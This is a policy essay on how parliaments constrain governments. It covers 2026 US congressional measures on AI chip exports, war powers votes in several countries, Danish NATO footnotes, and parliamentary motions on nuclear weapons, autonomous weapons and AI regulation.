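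House members questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. For years he had been certain that China wasn't getting smuggled Nvidia chips, but now he mostly answered that he didn't know or didn't recall (CBS News, *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*, 2026). He did deny that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, and he told the House that national security "must set the boundaries" (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*, 2026).

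Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had followed the export rules. In his opening statement, which CBS News published in *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), he said that Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to any company that diverted them to China.

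Scott and Warren both wanted to block chip exports, but they have different goals for AI policy. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Scott describes a global race "to control machine intelligence" that the United States must win, while Warren calls for reining in the "unlimited development" of AI. Support for the chip measures is therefore a poor guide to how many senators would accept limits on American developers.

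The Commerce Department also came under scrutiny. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said there was "an appearance" that it wasn't enforcing the controls. Hanson notes in *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* (2026) that Kennedy offered no specific evidence that the department had knowingly let chips through. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that other departments had agreed to put Megaspeed on a list of companies that threaten national security, but that the decision was up to Commerce.

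Lutnick agreed to testify on 10 December, then backed out. After senators threatened a subpoena and the White House got involved, he committed to appear on 17 December. The committee authorized a subpoena anyway, in case he changed his mind again. Lotz and Pantazi call the dispute one of the few issues on which Republicans in Congress have broadly defied Trump. The pressure clearly helped get a cabinet member to agree to answer questions in public, but it has not yet changed what his department licenses.

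The pressure may also have changed Nvidia's behavior before any new law passed. On 30 November, the day before the House questioned Huang, the company announced that it would require cloud computing customers outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for government audits. The Chip Security Act would require something similar. But Nvidia was facing a smuggling scandal, so it had good reason to take such a step even without the bill.

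### What the final bill would change

By 4 December, the leaders of both chambers had agreed to include all three measures in the final defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). They had not yet released the text, so the terms below are as reported and could still change.

| Measure | Main terms | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American customers come before exports to China | left out of the fiscal 2026 act |
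| AI OVERWATCH Act | no Blackwell-class chips for China for at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block licenses for other advanced chips | agreed for the fiscal 2027 bill |
| Chip Security Act | location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported chips | agreed for the fiscal 2027 bill |
| MATCH Act | limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines, with 150 days for partner countries to align their rules | agreed for the fiscal 2027 bill |

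The AI OVERWATCH Act would also cover Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely, in data centers abroad. Other terms have been softened, including a two-year ban on Blackwell sales that the House committee agreed on in January. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have barred companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current version would allow it with American permission.

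Scott's endorsement completed the deal, and the scandal probably helped to win it. But the scandal can't be the whole explanation, because the AI OVERWATCH Act was in the Senate's bill months before the hearings, and most of the House committee had backed it in January. The sponsors also had a year to learn from the loss of the GAIN AI Act.

The bill would constrain future decisions more than current ones. The January rule did not allow Blackwell sales to China, so the ban would mainly stop Trump from offering those chips in a later deal with Xi. H200 sales could still be licensed unless two-thirds of both chambers voted against a license. Nvidia had already stopped selling H200s to China, so the immediate effect on trade might be small.

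Trump could still veto the bill, but he would give up the warships he wants. If he signs it in December 2026, the Blackwell ban could expire as early as June 2028, seven months before his term ends. Unless Congress extends the ban by then, probably in another defense bill, the president would again decide whether to allow the exports.

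## Votes on sending troops

Legislatures vote on military deployments at different points. Germany's government needs parliament's approval before it sends armed forces abroad. British ministers usually consult the House of Commons first, but only by convention. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents now tend to act first, which leaves members to object afterwards. These differences allow a comparison between approval before a deployment and objection after it.

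### Germany's advance approval

In 1994, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it deploys armed forces abroad. A 2005 law set out the procedure. The government sends the Bundestag a request that states the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of troops, the cost and the duration. Members can approve or reject the request but can't amend it. Most mandates last up to a year, so the government needs the Bundestag's approval again to extend them. The Bundestag can also recall the troops early.

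The Bundestag has never rejected a request to send troops. It came close in November 2001, when several members of Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's coalition opposed sending troops to support the American campaign in Afghanistan. Schröder tied the deployment to a confidence vote, so rejecting it would have brought down the government. He won with two votes more than he needed.

The government and the Bundestag have also disagreed about which operations need consent. In 2003, German crews flew on NATO surveillance planes over Turkey during the Iraq war without a Bundestag vote. In 2008, long after the flights had ended, the court ruled that the government should have sought consent. Advance approval constrains the government least when operations are short. In an emergency, the government can act first and seek consent immediately afterwards. The court held in 2015 that if such an operation ends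 before the Bundestag can vote, the government has to explain it but doesn't need consent.

### Turkey refuses American troops

Turkey's constitution requires parliament to approve foreign troops on Turkish soil. In early 2003 the United States wanted to invade Iraq from the north as well as the south, and the Turkish government asked parliament to admit 62,000 American soldiers.

On 1 March, 264 deputies voted for the motion, 250 voted against and 19 abstained. The speaker first treated the motion as passed. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, he nullified the result 40 minutes later because the constitution requires a majority of the deputies present. With 533 present, the motion needed 267 votes and fell three short.

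The governing Justice and Development Party had a large majority, but many of its deputies rebelled. WSWS (2003), a socialist news site, put the rebels at nearly a third of the party. That figure must include deputies who abstained or stayed away, because the opposition cast most of the 250 votes against. In *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, Migdalovitz (2003) attributed the defeat to strains within the party, inexperienced leaders and overwhelming public opposition to the war. Turkey's powerful military had not actively supported the motion, and the president had suggested that it would be unconstitutional.

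The next day a senior party official said the motion was postponed "indefinitely" (RFE/RL, 2003). On 20 March, parliament approved a much narrower measure by 332 votes to 202. It let American planes cross Turkish airspace but not use Turkish bases or refuel in Turkey, according to MEED's *Turkish parliament approves US overflight rights* (2003). The government never held a second vote on the troops, and the American division meant for the northern front went to Kuwait instead.

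This is one of the clearest cases of a legislature changing what a state did. The government had reservations about the war, but its motion asking for permission to admit the troops shows what it had been willing to accept. The change came immediately after the legislature refused, and the government did not admit the troops without permission.

### Britain and Syria

A British prime minister can order military action without a vote, but in 2003 Tony Blair asked the Commons to approve the invasion of Iraq. By 2011, ministers had accepted a convention that the Commons should have a chance to debate a deployment beforehand, except in an emergency.

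On 21 August 2013, a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. David Cameron, the prime minister, wanted to join American strikes on the Syrian government and recalled Parliament from its summer break. His motion said that a response might require "military action that is legal, proportionate and focused on saving lives". To win over doubters, he had already promised that Parliament would vote again before British forces took part.

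UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013) records that the Commons rejected the motion on 29 August by 285 votes to 272, and a Labour amendment by 332 votes to 220. According to Astro Awani's *British parliament rejects military action in Syria*, Labour had wanted "compelling" evidence that the Syrian government was responsible before it would commit to any action. British intelligence considered it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible.

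Thirty of Cameron's Conservatives and nine Liberal Democrats, his coalition partners, voted against him. Many members remembered that Blair's case for invading Iraq had rested on faulty intelligence. They wanted to hear from the UN inspectors in Syria first, and they worried about being drawn into a civil war. The result surprised almost everyone. SIPRI (2013), a Swedish research institute, noted that no member had taken the vote lightly.

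Cameron could still have ordered strikes, since both the motion and the amendment had left military action open and the Commons had not clearly ruled it out. But he told members that Parliament evidently did not want British military action: "I get that and the government will act accordingly" (New Statesman). Britain stayed out, and two days later President Barack Obama asked Congress to authorize American strikes. Neither chamber had voted when Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons under a plan that the United States and Russia had negotiated.

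The convention has had less force since then. Cameron won votes in 2014 and 2015 on bombing the Islamic State group, after waiting until he was confident of a majority. In 2016, the government decided not to put the convention into law. Theresa May joined strikes on Syria in April 2018 without a vote and explained her decision to the Commons afterwards. Rishi Sunak did the same in January 2024, when British aircraft attacked the Houthi movement in Yemen. A convention restrains prime ministers who believe that ignoring it would damage them, and May and Sunak evidently did not believe this.

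### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, near the end of the Vietnam War, by overriding President Richard Nixon's veto. Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) describes how it works:

- The president must notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent.
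- The president must end the operation after 60 days unless Congress has authorized it or extended the deadline. The president can take another 30 days if the troops need that time to withdraw safely.
- Congress can order the forces out at any time by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president doesn't sign.

The 60-day limit formally gives Congress a power similar to the Bundestag's, because an operation is supposed to end if members do nothing. But presidents have avoided the limit by arguing that it doesn't apply.

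The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha* undercut Congress's first procedure for blocking arms sales and, for the same reason, made the concurrent resolution legally doubtful. Congress responded that year by creating a faster Senate procedure for joint resolutions, which have the force of law but which the president can veto.

Presidents have mostly sent the required notices, but the Reiss Center on Law and Security, which studied decades of them, found that the information was often ambiguous and sometimes incomplete. The law doesn't define "hostilities". The House committee that wrote the law said the word covered confrontations where no shots had been fired but there was a clear danger of armed conflict. Later administrations have used much narrower definitions.

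Obama's argument about Libya is the best-known example. American forces began bombing in March 2011 and soon moved to a supporting role in a NATO campaign, though American drones continued to launch strikes. The 60 days ran out in May. In June, the administration told Congress that the operation did not amount to hostilities, because it involved no sustained fighting, no exchanges of fire and no American ground troops. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, stressed that the mission, the risk to American forces, the danger of escalation and the means used were limited. The House refused to authorize the operation but rejected a bill to restrict its funding, and the campaign continued until October.

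Koh's argument matters for military AI because it depends heavily on the danger to American personnel. An administration that accepted it could apply it to a long campaign by autonomous weapons, no matter how many people the weapons killed, as long as the enemy could not shoot back at Americans.

### Two vetoes

Congress passed its first joint resolution under the 1983 procedure in April 2019. It would have ended American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen. Donald Trump vetoed it, and the Senate voted 53 to 45 to override him, short of the two-thirds required.

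Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, points out that after the veto the same bipartisan group got limits on some activities in Yemen into the annual defense bills, which Trump accepted because he needed the rest of the legislation. The Pentagon had also stopped refueling Saudi aircraft in November 2018, a month before the Senate first voted to end the support. Congressional anger was probably one reason, but Saudi agents' murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October had also damaged relations with Riyadh.

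The second veto concerned Iran. After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, both chambers voted to bar hostilities against Iran without congressional authorization. Trump vetoed the resolution in May, and only 49 senators voted to override. No war followed that year, but the crisis had eased by the time Congress finished voting.

### Venezuela and a promise to ask first

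Congress held many more of these votes in Trump's second term. In June 2025, after American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, the Senate voted 53 to 47 to reject a resolution against further hostilities (States Newsroom (2025)).

On 3 January 2026, American special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Within days, five Republican senators joined the Democrats to advance a resolution against further military action there. Trump wrote that the five "should never be elected to office again". On 14 January, two of them, Todd Young and Josh Hawley, changed sides, and Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie to block the measure. A similar resolution failed in the House on a 215–215 tie, after Republican leaders held the vote open for about an hour so that a supporter of the president could arrive (States Newsroom, 2026).

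Young got a promise from the administration in return for his vote. States Newsroom's *War powers resolution fails in US Senate after 2 Republicans flip* (2026) quotes his statement that the administration had agreed to request authorization before any major operation that put American forces in Venezuela. The promise wasn't in a statute and covered only Venezuela. Six weeks later, Trump went to war with Iran without asking Congress.

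### Majorities that did not end a war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The following week, the Senate voted 53 to 47 to reject a resolution to limit the war (JURIST, *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran* (2026)), and the House did the same by 219 to 212 (Jalonick, Mascaro and Groves (2026)). Party loyalty explains the result better than the common criticism that members of Congress avoid these votes because they don't want responsibility for wars. Only a few members in either chamber broke with their party. Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War* (2026) notes that the criticism hardly fits the votes, since nearly half of the members voted to require the president to ask Congress for approval.

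As the war went on, the margin in the House shrank. Opponents of the war lost by one vote on 16 April (Associated Press, *House rejects effort to withdraw U.S. forces from Iran war*, 2026) and tied 212–212 on 14 May (Bloomberg Government, *US House Lawmakers Reject Iran War Powers Effort in Tied Vote*, 2026). By the May vote, the 60 days had passed. On 3 June, the House voted 215–208 to adopt a concurrent resolution directing Trump to withdraw American forces from the hostilities.

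The Senate adopted the House-passed Iran resolution on 23 June by 50 votes to 48. CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported that no such measure had previously cleared both chambers. Four Republicans supported it, including Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who had just lost a primary to a candidate Trump endorsed. States Newsroom's *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump* (2026) lists two Republicans who didn't vote. If both had voted no, the vote would have tied and the resolution would have failed.

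The White House said the war powers resolution had "no significance" (ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026)). Trump attacked the senators who had backed it, and the next day the Senate reversed course on a separate resolution, according to NPR's *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war* (2026).

The administration also justified ignoring the 60-day limit by saying that hostilities had ended with a ceasefire on 7 April, before the time ran out. But the navy kept blockading Iranian ports, and the two sides still exchanged fire. In Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026), the former White House lawyer Tess Bridgeman calls the argument implausible even under the executive's own definition of hostilities. When American strikes resumed in July, Trump implied that they had restarted the 60-day period (Jewish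 Insider, 2026). If a president can pause a war and then claim another 60 days, the limit has little practical effect.

The House passed a second resolution on 23 July by 214 votes to 208, and the Senate blocked its own version the same day by 49 to 47 (Geo News' *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers* (2026)). The Senate rejected a third House resolution on 19 November by 51 votes to 48. During that debate, Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, said Trump had still not complied with the June resolution (Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026)).

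The June vote had little visible effect on what the United States did. Trump was already negotiating with Iran and had lifted the blockade under an interim deal before the Senate voted. The earlier votes in May and June may have encouraged him to seek that deal, but so may the war's unpopularity and the disruption of oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Strikes resumed a month later, which is good evidence that he didn't consider himself bound by the vote.

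The resolution could still matter in court. Anderson, a former State Department lawyer, says the executive defends its power to use force partly by pointing to past Congresses that did not object. A resolution adopted by both chambers weakens that argument. Judges have usually declined to rule on wars, but some have suggested that they might if Congress and the president were clearly at an impasse. In July, Representatives John Larson and Gregory Meeks proposed that the House sue to enforce the resolution (Office of Rep. John B. Larson, *Larson, Meeks File Resolution to Enforce War Powers Resolution in Court*, 2026). Suing would require another vote in the House, which the president's party controls.

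### Influence without a winning vote

Statistical studies suggest that Congress affects American military action more than these defeats imply. William Howell and Jon Pevehouse, in *Presidents, Congress, and the Use of Force* (2005), counted American uses of force in each quarter from 1945 to 2000. They compared the counts with the strength of the president's party in Congress, allowing for influences such as the economy, the president's popularity and conditions abroad. Presidents used major force more often when their party was stronger in Congress, but party strength made no clear difference to minor uses.

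A count of military actions can mislead if the world is more dangerous under some Congresses than others. Howell and Pevehouse's 2007 book *While Dangers Gather* therefore examines thousands of foreign events that might have prompted a president to use force. Presidents with strong support in Congress were more likely to respond militarily, and they responded sooner. This makes it more convincing that Congress influences the president's decision, but party strength is still not random, because voters who are tired of war may both elect more members of the opposition and make the president cautious.

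In *After the Rubicon* (2010), Douglas Kriner used statistical models to study how long American military actions lasted. He found that they tended to be shorter when the opposition party was stronger in Congress and when members took formal steps against them. He argues that hearings and votes have an effect even when they fail to end an operation, because they turn the public against it and lead the president to expect more political damage from continuing.

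One of Kriner's cases is Lebanon. In October 1983, Congress authorized Ronald Reagan to keep marines there for 18 months. A truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen that month, opposition in Congress grew, and Reagan announced their withdrawal in February 1984. But the Lebanese army was also collapsing by then. Kriner's evidence has this problem in general, because members object most to operations that are going badly, which presidents have other reasons to end.

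Objecting after the fact can therefore work, but slowly and more through politics than law. It also seems to work only when the president worries about the political consequences. The Iran votes fit the findings on party strength, since Trump's party controlled both chambers when he started the war, but one war is weak evidence for a pattern across 55 years.

### Why refusals are rare

Comparing countries should show whether requiring advance approval makes a state less likely to fight. In *Bringing Democracy Back In* (2015), Sandra Dieterich, Hartwig Hummel and Stefan Marschall examined 25 European countries at the time of the 2003 Iraq war, which European publics mostly opposed. They found that countries whose parliaments had strong powers over deployments generally took less part in the war.

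Wolfgang Wagner's *Is There a Parliamentary Peace?* (2018) looked at interventions from Kosovo in 1999 to the campaign against Islamic State, and found much weaker support for the idea. Iraq may have been unusual. A parliament's veto matters most when the government wants to act and its voters don't, and governments and parliaments agreed about most of the other interventions.

Selection also skews the voting record, because governments anticipate parliament's reaction and mostly submit requests that will pass. The Bundestag has approved every request, which could mean that it would approve anything or that German governments propose only what it will accept. The governments in Ankara and London lost because they misjudged their own members, so those votes are valuable evidence but not typical cases.

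A country's rules may also reflect its existing attitudes to war. Germans gave their parliament a strong role partly because of their history, which would have made them cautious under any rules. Dirk Peters and Wagner found that several central and eastern European countries loosened parliamentary control of deployments around the time they joined NATO. A state that wants to send troops more freely can change the rules first.

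### Approval before the act, objection after it

| Country | When the legislature votes | If there is no majority either way | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | before | no deployment | emergencies, and disputes over what needs consent |
| Turkey, for foreign troops | before | no deployment | a narrower request |
| Britain | usually before, by convention | ministers can still act | declaring the case urgent |
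| United States, in practice | after | the operation continues | a narrow definition of hostilities, or a veto |

Turkey's deployment did not go ahead even though more deputies voted for it than against it, while the United States remained at war after majorities in both chambers voted against the war. Different legal systems explain part of this contrast, but the timing of the vote matters too. A government that needs approval in advance has to find a majority, whereas once an operation is under way, its opponents have to find one, and members are voting on troops already in danger. In July, Representative Brian Mast, who led the opposition to the House's Iran resolution, told its supporters that belittling the mission demeaned those who had died in it.

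The same reasoning applies to an AI system, and in one respect more strongly. A government can bring soldiers home, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the files needed to run it and other people have copied them. Even when the developer keeps control, businesses and agencies may soon depend on the model, and they would then lobby against withdrawing it. A law that requires approval before release would therefore constrain a developer or a ministry much more than a power to object later would.

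Such a law would have to define the act that needs approval more carefully than the War Powers Resolution defined hostilities. If it covered only public release, a company could run a dangerous model internally for months without approval. If it covered only weapons that put soldiers at risk, it would miss much of military AI, which is attractive partly because it keeps soldiers out of danger. An emergency exception would also be easy to abuse, because an AI system can finish a cyberattack before a parliament can meet.

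Parliaments could not vote on every model or software update, so they would probably have to set the conditions in law and leave individual approvals to a regulator. One useful condition would be an expiry date, like those in Germany's troop mandates. A developer or defense ministry would then have to seek approval again after a year, by which time the system might be able to do things nobody considered when it was first approved.

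## Motions that instruct a government

A motion needs only one vote in one chamber. Its supporters don't have to draft a law, find money or win over a second chamber, so a parliament can respond to a scandal or a speech within days. Ministers can respond just as easily, sometimes with only a letter.

### How ministers handle a motion

A Dutch motion usually ends by asking the government to do something. Before the vote, the minister either advises the House of Representatives to reject the motion or leaves the decision to its members. The minister may also offer to drop the objection if the motion's author accepts a weaker reading.

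*Opkomende en toekomstige technologieën*, the transcript of a Dutch debate in early 2025, shows this bargaining. Six Dijkstra, a member of one of the governing parties, wanted AI models to run on the government's own systems unless this was impossible or there were weighty reasons against it. The state secretary, Szabó, said the government lacked the capacity. He would leave the motion to the House only if he could read it as asking for models to run locally when there were weighty reasons to do so. Six Dijkstra replied that this was a different motion and put off the vote. On 11 March the House unanimously adopted an amended version, which still treated weighty reasons as grounds for not running models locally (Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Opkomende en toekomstige technologieën* (2025)).

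Ministers influence many motions before the House votes on them. A government may therefore carry out most of the motions it receives because it persuaded the members proposing them to drop demands it disliked.

An adopted motion is seldom legally binding because it isn't a statute, and courts will not normally enforce it. Its force depends on whether the parties that support it could bring down the government for ignoring it. That is a real danger for a minority government, or for a coalition when one of its parties supports the motion, but seldom for a majority government.

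A parliament has little to threaten a government with once that government has resigned. Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government had resigned in July 2023 and was staying on only until a new one could take over. That September, the House asked every ministry to analyse AI's possible effects, adopting the motion even though Rutte called it too bureaucratic. According to *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, the government responded with a generic letter that listed the main risks and promised to watch developments closely. Laurens Dassen, who wrote the paper, leads Volt, a small pro-European party that had pushed for the analysis, so he was not a neutral judge of the reply.

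### Denmark's footnotes

Motions had much more effect in Denmark in the 1980s. In September 1982 Poul Schlüter, a Conservative, formed a minority government of four parties. It relied on the votes of the Social Liberals, a small centrist party, for its economic policy. But on security the Social Liberals voted with the Social Democrats and several smaller left-wing parties, and together they had more seats than the government. Danes called this group the "alternative majority".

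The main dispute was over NATO's 1979 decision to put new medium-range nuclear missiles in western Europe unless the Soviet Union removed its own. A Social Democratic government had supported the decision, with reservations. The party turned against the missiles once it was in opposition and had the support of a strong peace movement. Schlüter wanted to move closer to NATO's position.

The alternative majority used motions to tell ministers what to support in NATO. In December 1982 the Folketing, the Danish parliament, suspended Denmark's payments toward the missile bases. In May 1983 it instructed the government to seek more time for talks with Moscow before any missiles arrived. Aarhus University's *Foreign policy* counts 23 such motions between 1982 and 1988. Mariager's *Den brede enigheds ophør* counts just under 30 security motions that the Social Democrats backed, only some of which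 opposed NATO's policies.

NATO decides by consensus, so a country that disagrees with a joint statement can in principle block it. Danish ministers instead let the text go ahead with a footnote recording Denmark's reservations, and the episode became known as the "footnote policy".

### Why Schlüter complied

Under the Danish constitution, a prime minister has to resign or call an election after losing a vote of no confidence, but not after losing a vote on NATO. The Social Liberals didn't want to bring Schlüter down, because they supported his economic program. He didn't want to resign over missiles and hand power to the Social Democrats. But the parties that adopted the motions had the votes to remove him if he openly defied them, so complying was the only way to keep both his office and his economic policy.

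Petersen (2012), in *'Footnoting' as a political instrument*, describes the government as choosing to "live with" the footnotes to keep power. This was unusual even in Denmark, where governments had been expected to resign once they lost their majority on a major policy.

Denmark's footnotes in NATO are strong evidence that a legislature changed a national position. The government had made clear that it wanted the opposite, and its reservations followed the motions. The foreign minister, Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, deeply resented having to deliver them. A change in public opinion can't explain the footnotes by itself, because the government disagreed with the peace movement, which had to work through the parties in the Folketing to influence it.

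*Forspil til fodnoter. Socialdemokratiets udenrigs- og sikkerhedspolitik 1979-82* rejects the common criticism that the footnotes were only an opposition trick, because the Social Democrats had been divided over security since their last years in government. Their prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, had often criticized American policy, to the dismay of his own defense minister. The party may have had tactical motives too, but its doubts about the missiles began before it went into opposition.

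The motions changed what Denmark said in NATO and, to a small extent, what it paid for. They didn't stop the missiles, which began to arrive in Britain, West Germany and Italy in late 1983. Denmark was never going to host any. A footnote embarrassed the government in front of its allies but did it little other harm, so it was easier for the government to comply with one motion after another.

### How the practice ended

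On 14 April 1988, the alternative majority went further and passed a resolution telling the government to inform the captains of visiting NATO ships that Denmark banned nuclear weapons from its territory. Until then, Denmark had merely assumed that visitors respected the ban. The United States and Britain saw the resolution as a threat to their policy of refusing to confirm or deny whether any particular ship carried nuclear weapons.

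The resolution required less than its critics suggested. Nukestrat, a website on nuclear weapons policy, points out that the resolution did not require a captain to declare anything. The American secretary of state, George Shultz, seems to have known this. In a statement the next day, he objected to carrying out the resolution in a way that conflicted with American policy, which implied that it might be carried out without such a conflict.

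Schlüter called an election for 10 May, but neither the supporters nor the opponents of stricter rules on nuclear weapons won a clear majority, the Los Angeles Times reported in *NATO Issue Unresolved by Divided Vote in Denmark*. The footnotes stopped because the Social Liberals, who had already signaled that they wanted to leave the alternative majority, joined Schlüter's government after the election. They could no longer vote against its security policy without endangering their own government.

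Norway had a similar dispute over the missiles, but no working alternative majority formed there. Schmidt (2018) explains in *Socialdemokratiet, Arbeiderpartiet og INF-spørgsmålet 1979-83* that such a majority would have depended on rebels from three centrist parties, whereas the Danish majority could count on the Social Liberals as a party. Two of the three Norwegian parties entered the government in 1983, the year the dispute began to ease, and the Conservatives and Labour agreed on a compromise in 1984. In both countries, the conflict ended more because centrist parties joined the government than because of any argument about the missiles.

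### Three answers on the nuclear ban treaty

In 2016 and 2017, governments that opposed nuclear weapons pushed for a treaty to ban them, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The nuclear powers and most of their allies boycotted the negotiations. The parliaments of the Netherlands, Switzerland and Norway pressured their governments, with different results.

| Country | UN committee vote in October 2016 to open talks | Talks in 2017 | Vote on the treaty text in July 2017 |
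|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | abstained | took part | against |
| Switzerland | abstained | took part | in favor |
| Norway | against | stayed away | absent |

In 2016, prompted by a citizens' petition, the Dutch House urged its government to take part in international talks on banning nuclear weapons. The motion had the support of the Labour Party, the junior coalition partner, whose member Bert Koenders was foreign minister. The United States had asked its NATO allies to vote against opening the talks. In the committee vote, the Netherlands abstained and all the other allies voted against. The Netherlands was then the only NATO member to attend the talks.

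Parliament very probably changed both decisions. The Netherlands had the same alliance commitments as its neighbors and is widely believed to host American nuclear bombs, so without pressure at home it would most likely have voted as they did. But its view of the treaty didn't change. The Dutch delegation argued that the text was incompatible with NATO membership and too weak on verification, and cast the only vote against it. The government had taken part in the talks, as the House asked, but a motion to attend talks doesn't determine how a delegation votes at the end of them.

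Switzerland had no NATO commitments, and it voted for the treaty text. In 2018 both chambers of its parliament used a motion to instruct the government to sign and ratify the treaty. A Swiss motion adopted by both chambers is a formal instruction, so it is formally stronger than a Dutch or Danish motion. The government still declined to join after several reviews, most recently in March 2024. It argued then that membership was not in the country's interest in the new security situation.

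The Swiss government could refuse because parliament elects its seven members for fixed four-year terms and can't remove them with a vote of no confidence. The motions Schlüter faced had less formal weight, but he obeyed them because the parties behind them could have ended his government. A motion's formal status seems to matter less than whether the majority can punish a refusal and cares enough to do it.

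Norway's parliament constrained its government less. In April 2016 it asked the government to work for a legally binding framework for a world without nuclear weapons, but as a long-term aim, so ministers could claim to accept the request while voting against the treaty talks and staying away from them. Norway did attend the first meeting of the treaty's members in 2022, as an observer. By then a new government was in power, and its parties had agreed to attend when they took office. The change of government explains Norway's attendance better than the 2016 motion does.

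### When Belgium legislated instead

Belgium's parliament has banned weapons by statute. In 1995 it became the first in the world to ban antipersonnel landmines, through a law proposed by senators. Other governments agreed the Ottawa Convention two years later. In 2006 it was also the first to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and an international ban followed in 2008.

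These laws bound the armed forces as soon as they took effect. A later government could not set them aside with a letter or reinterpret them in a speech. It would have needed a new majority to repeal them. The laws also changed Belgium's position abroad, since its diplomats could hardly defend weapons that Belgium had outlawed. It is less clear that Belgium caused the treaties. Other governments and a large international campaign also sought them, and the landmine treaty drew much of its support from a Canadian initiative.

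It helped the statutes that everyone could tell what a landmine was and that Belgium could give landmines up without losing much military strength. Military AI is harder to identify, and giving it up would mean losing more military strength.

### Resolutions on autonomous weapons

In July 2018, Belgium's lower chamber adopted a resolution, rather than a law, on autonomous weapons. The resolution asked the government to work for an international ban and to make sure that the Belgian army never used such weapons.

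The Belgian government was slow to act on parliament's 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons. In 2020, Human Rights Watch listed 30 countries that had called for a ban, and Belgium wasn't among them. Belgium did support the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons from 2023 onward, but this is weak evidence that the 2018 resolution influenced the government, because nearly every EU member voted the same way, whether or not its parliament had asked it to.

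The Dutch government's position changed more clearly. In the mid-2010s it opposed a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. In 2022 it joined Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden in proposing to prohibit weapons that operate completely outside human control and to regulate other autonomous weapons. Members of the Dutch House had pressed for binding rules in the meantime. Their motions may have helped, but nothing identifies them as the cause. The government's own expert advisers also recommended regulation in 2021, and parliaments had played different roles in the other countries that made the proposal.

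Legislators sometimes use motions to ask a government for what it is already doing. In *Motie van het lid Olger van Dijk c.s*, Van Dijk (2024) asked the Dutch government on 4 December 2024 to keep playing a leading role in international talks on military AI. The motion noted that the Netherlands had organized two conferences on the subject with South Korea. The month before, the two countries had also won a UN committee's approval for a resolution on military AI. In February 2026 the Netherlands endorsed another set of non-binding principles at a third conference, in Spain, while the United States and China did not. These actions are consistent with the motion, but the government was already following this policy when the motion was made.

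The European Parliament adopted a broader resolution in September 2018. It asked the EU's member states to agree on a common position before talks in Geneva that November, and to work for a treaty banning weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. The member states never agreed on such a ban. They did let the EU make statements in Geneva insisting that humans should decide on the use of lethal force, but several governments already held that view.

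Parliament had more success where it shared the power to legislate. Unlike the resolution, the 2021 regulation that set up the European Defence Fund limits what officials can fund. The fund, which pays for military research and development, can't support lethal autonomous weapons that don't allow meaningful human control over strikes on people, except for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. National armies can still develop the excluded weapons with their own money, so the regulation restricts much less than the treaty Parliament had asked for.

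The Geneva talks of November 2026 ended in consensus, without a vote, so their outcome can't show which governments followed their parliaments' instructions. If a treaty does reach a vote, it will be much easier to check whether a government complied with a national motion specifying how to vote than with one calling for leadership or dialogue.

### Superintelligence and an AI treaty

Dutch members have recently begun to ask for limits on AI in general, including superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In June 2026 Dassen asked the House to back about 18 proposals for government action. One was to form a worldwide coalition to ban AI that poses too great a risk to human dignity and to negotiate a non-proliferation treaty modeled on the nuclear one. Another was to develop a way to check how and where AI chips are used, with help from companies such as ASML.

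Dassen's note also shows that the House had given AI little attention. Members proposed their first three motions on the subject in 2022, out of a record 5,010 motions that year. In recent years, AI motions averaged about 25 a year, roughly half a percent of the total. Most of the motions Dassen examined were about AI's opportunities, such as using more of it in schools and hospitals. Another 29 expressed some concern, but only eight asked the government to regulate.

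In *Reactie op de initiatiefnota ‘Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI’* (2026), dated 25 September, the government thanked Dassen and agreed that AI's impact on the economy and society would keep growing. It wanted the country to use the opportunities while keeping control of the effects. Neither position commits the government to negotiating a treaty.

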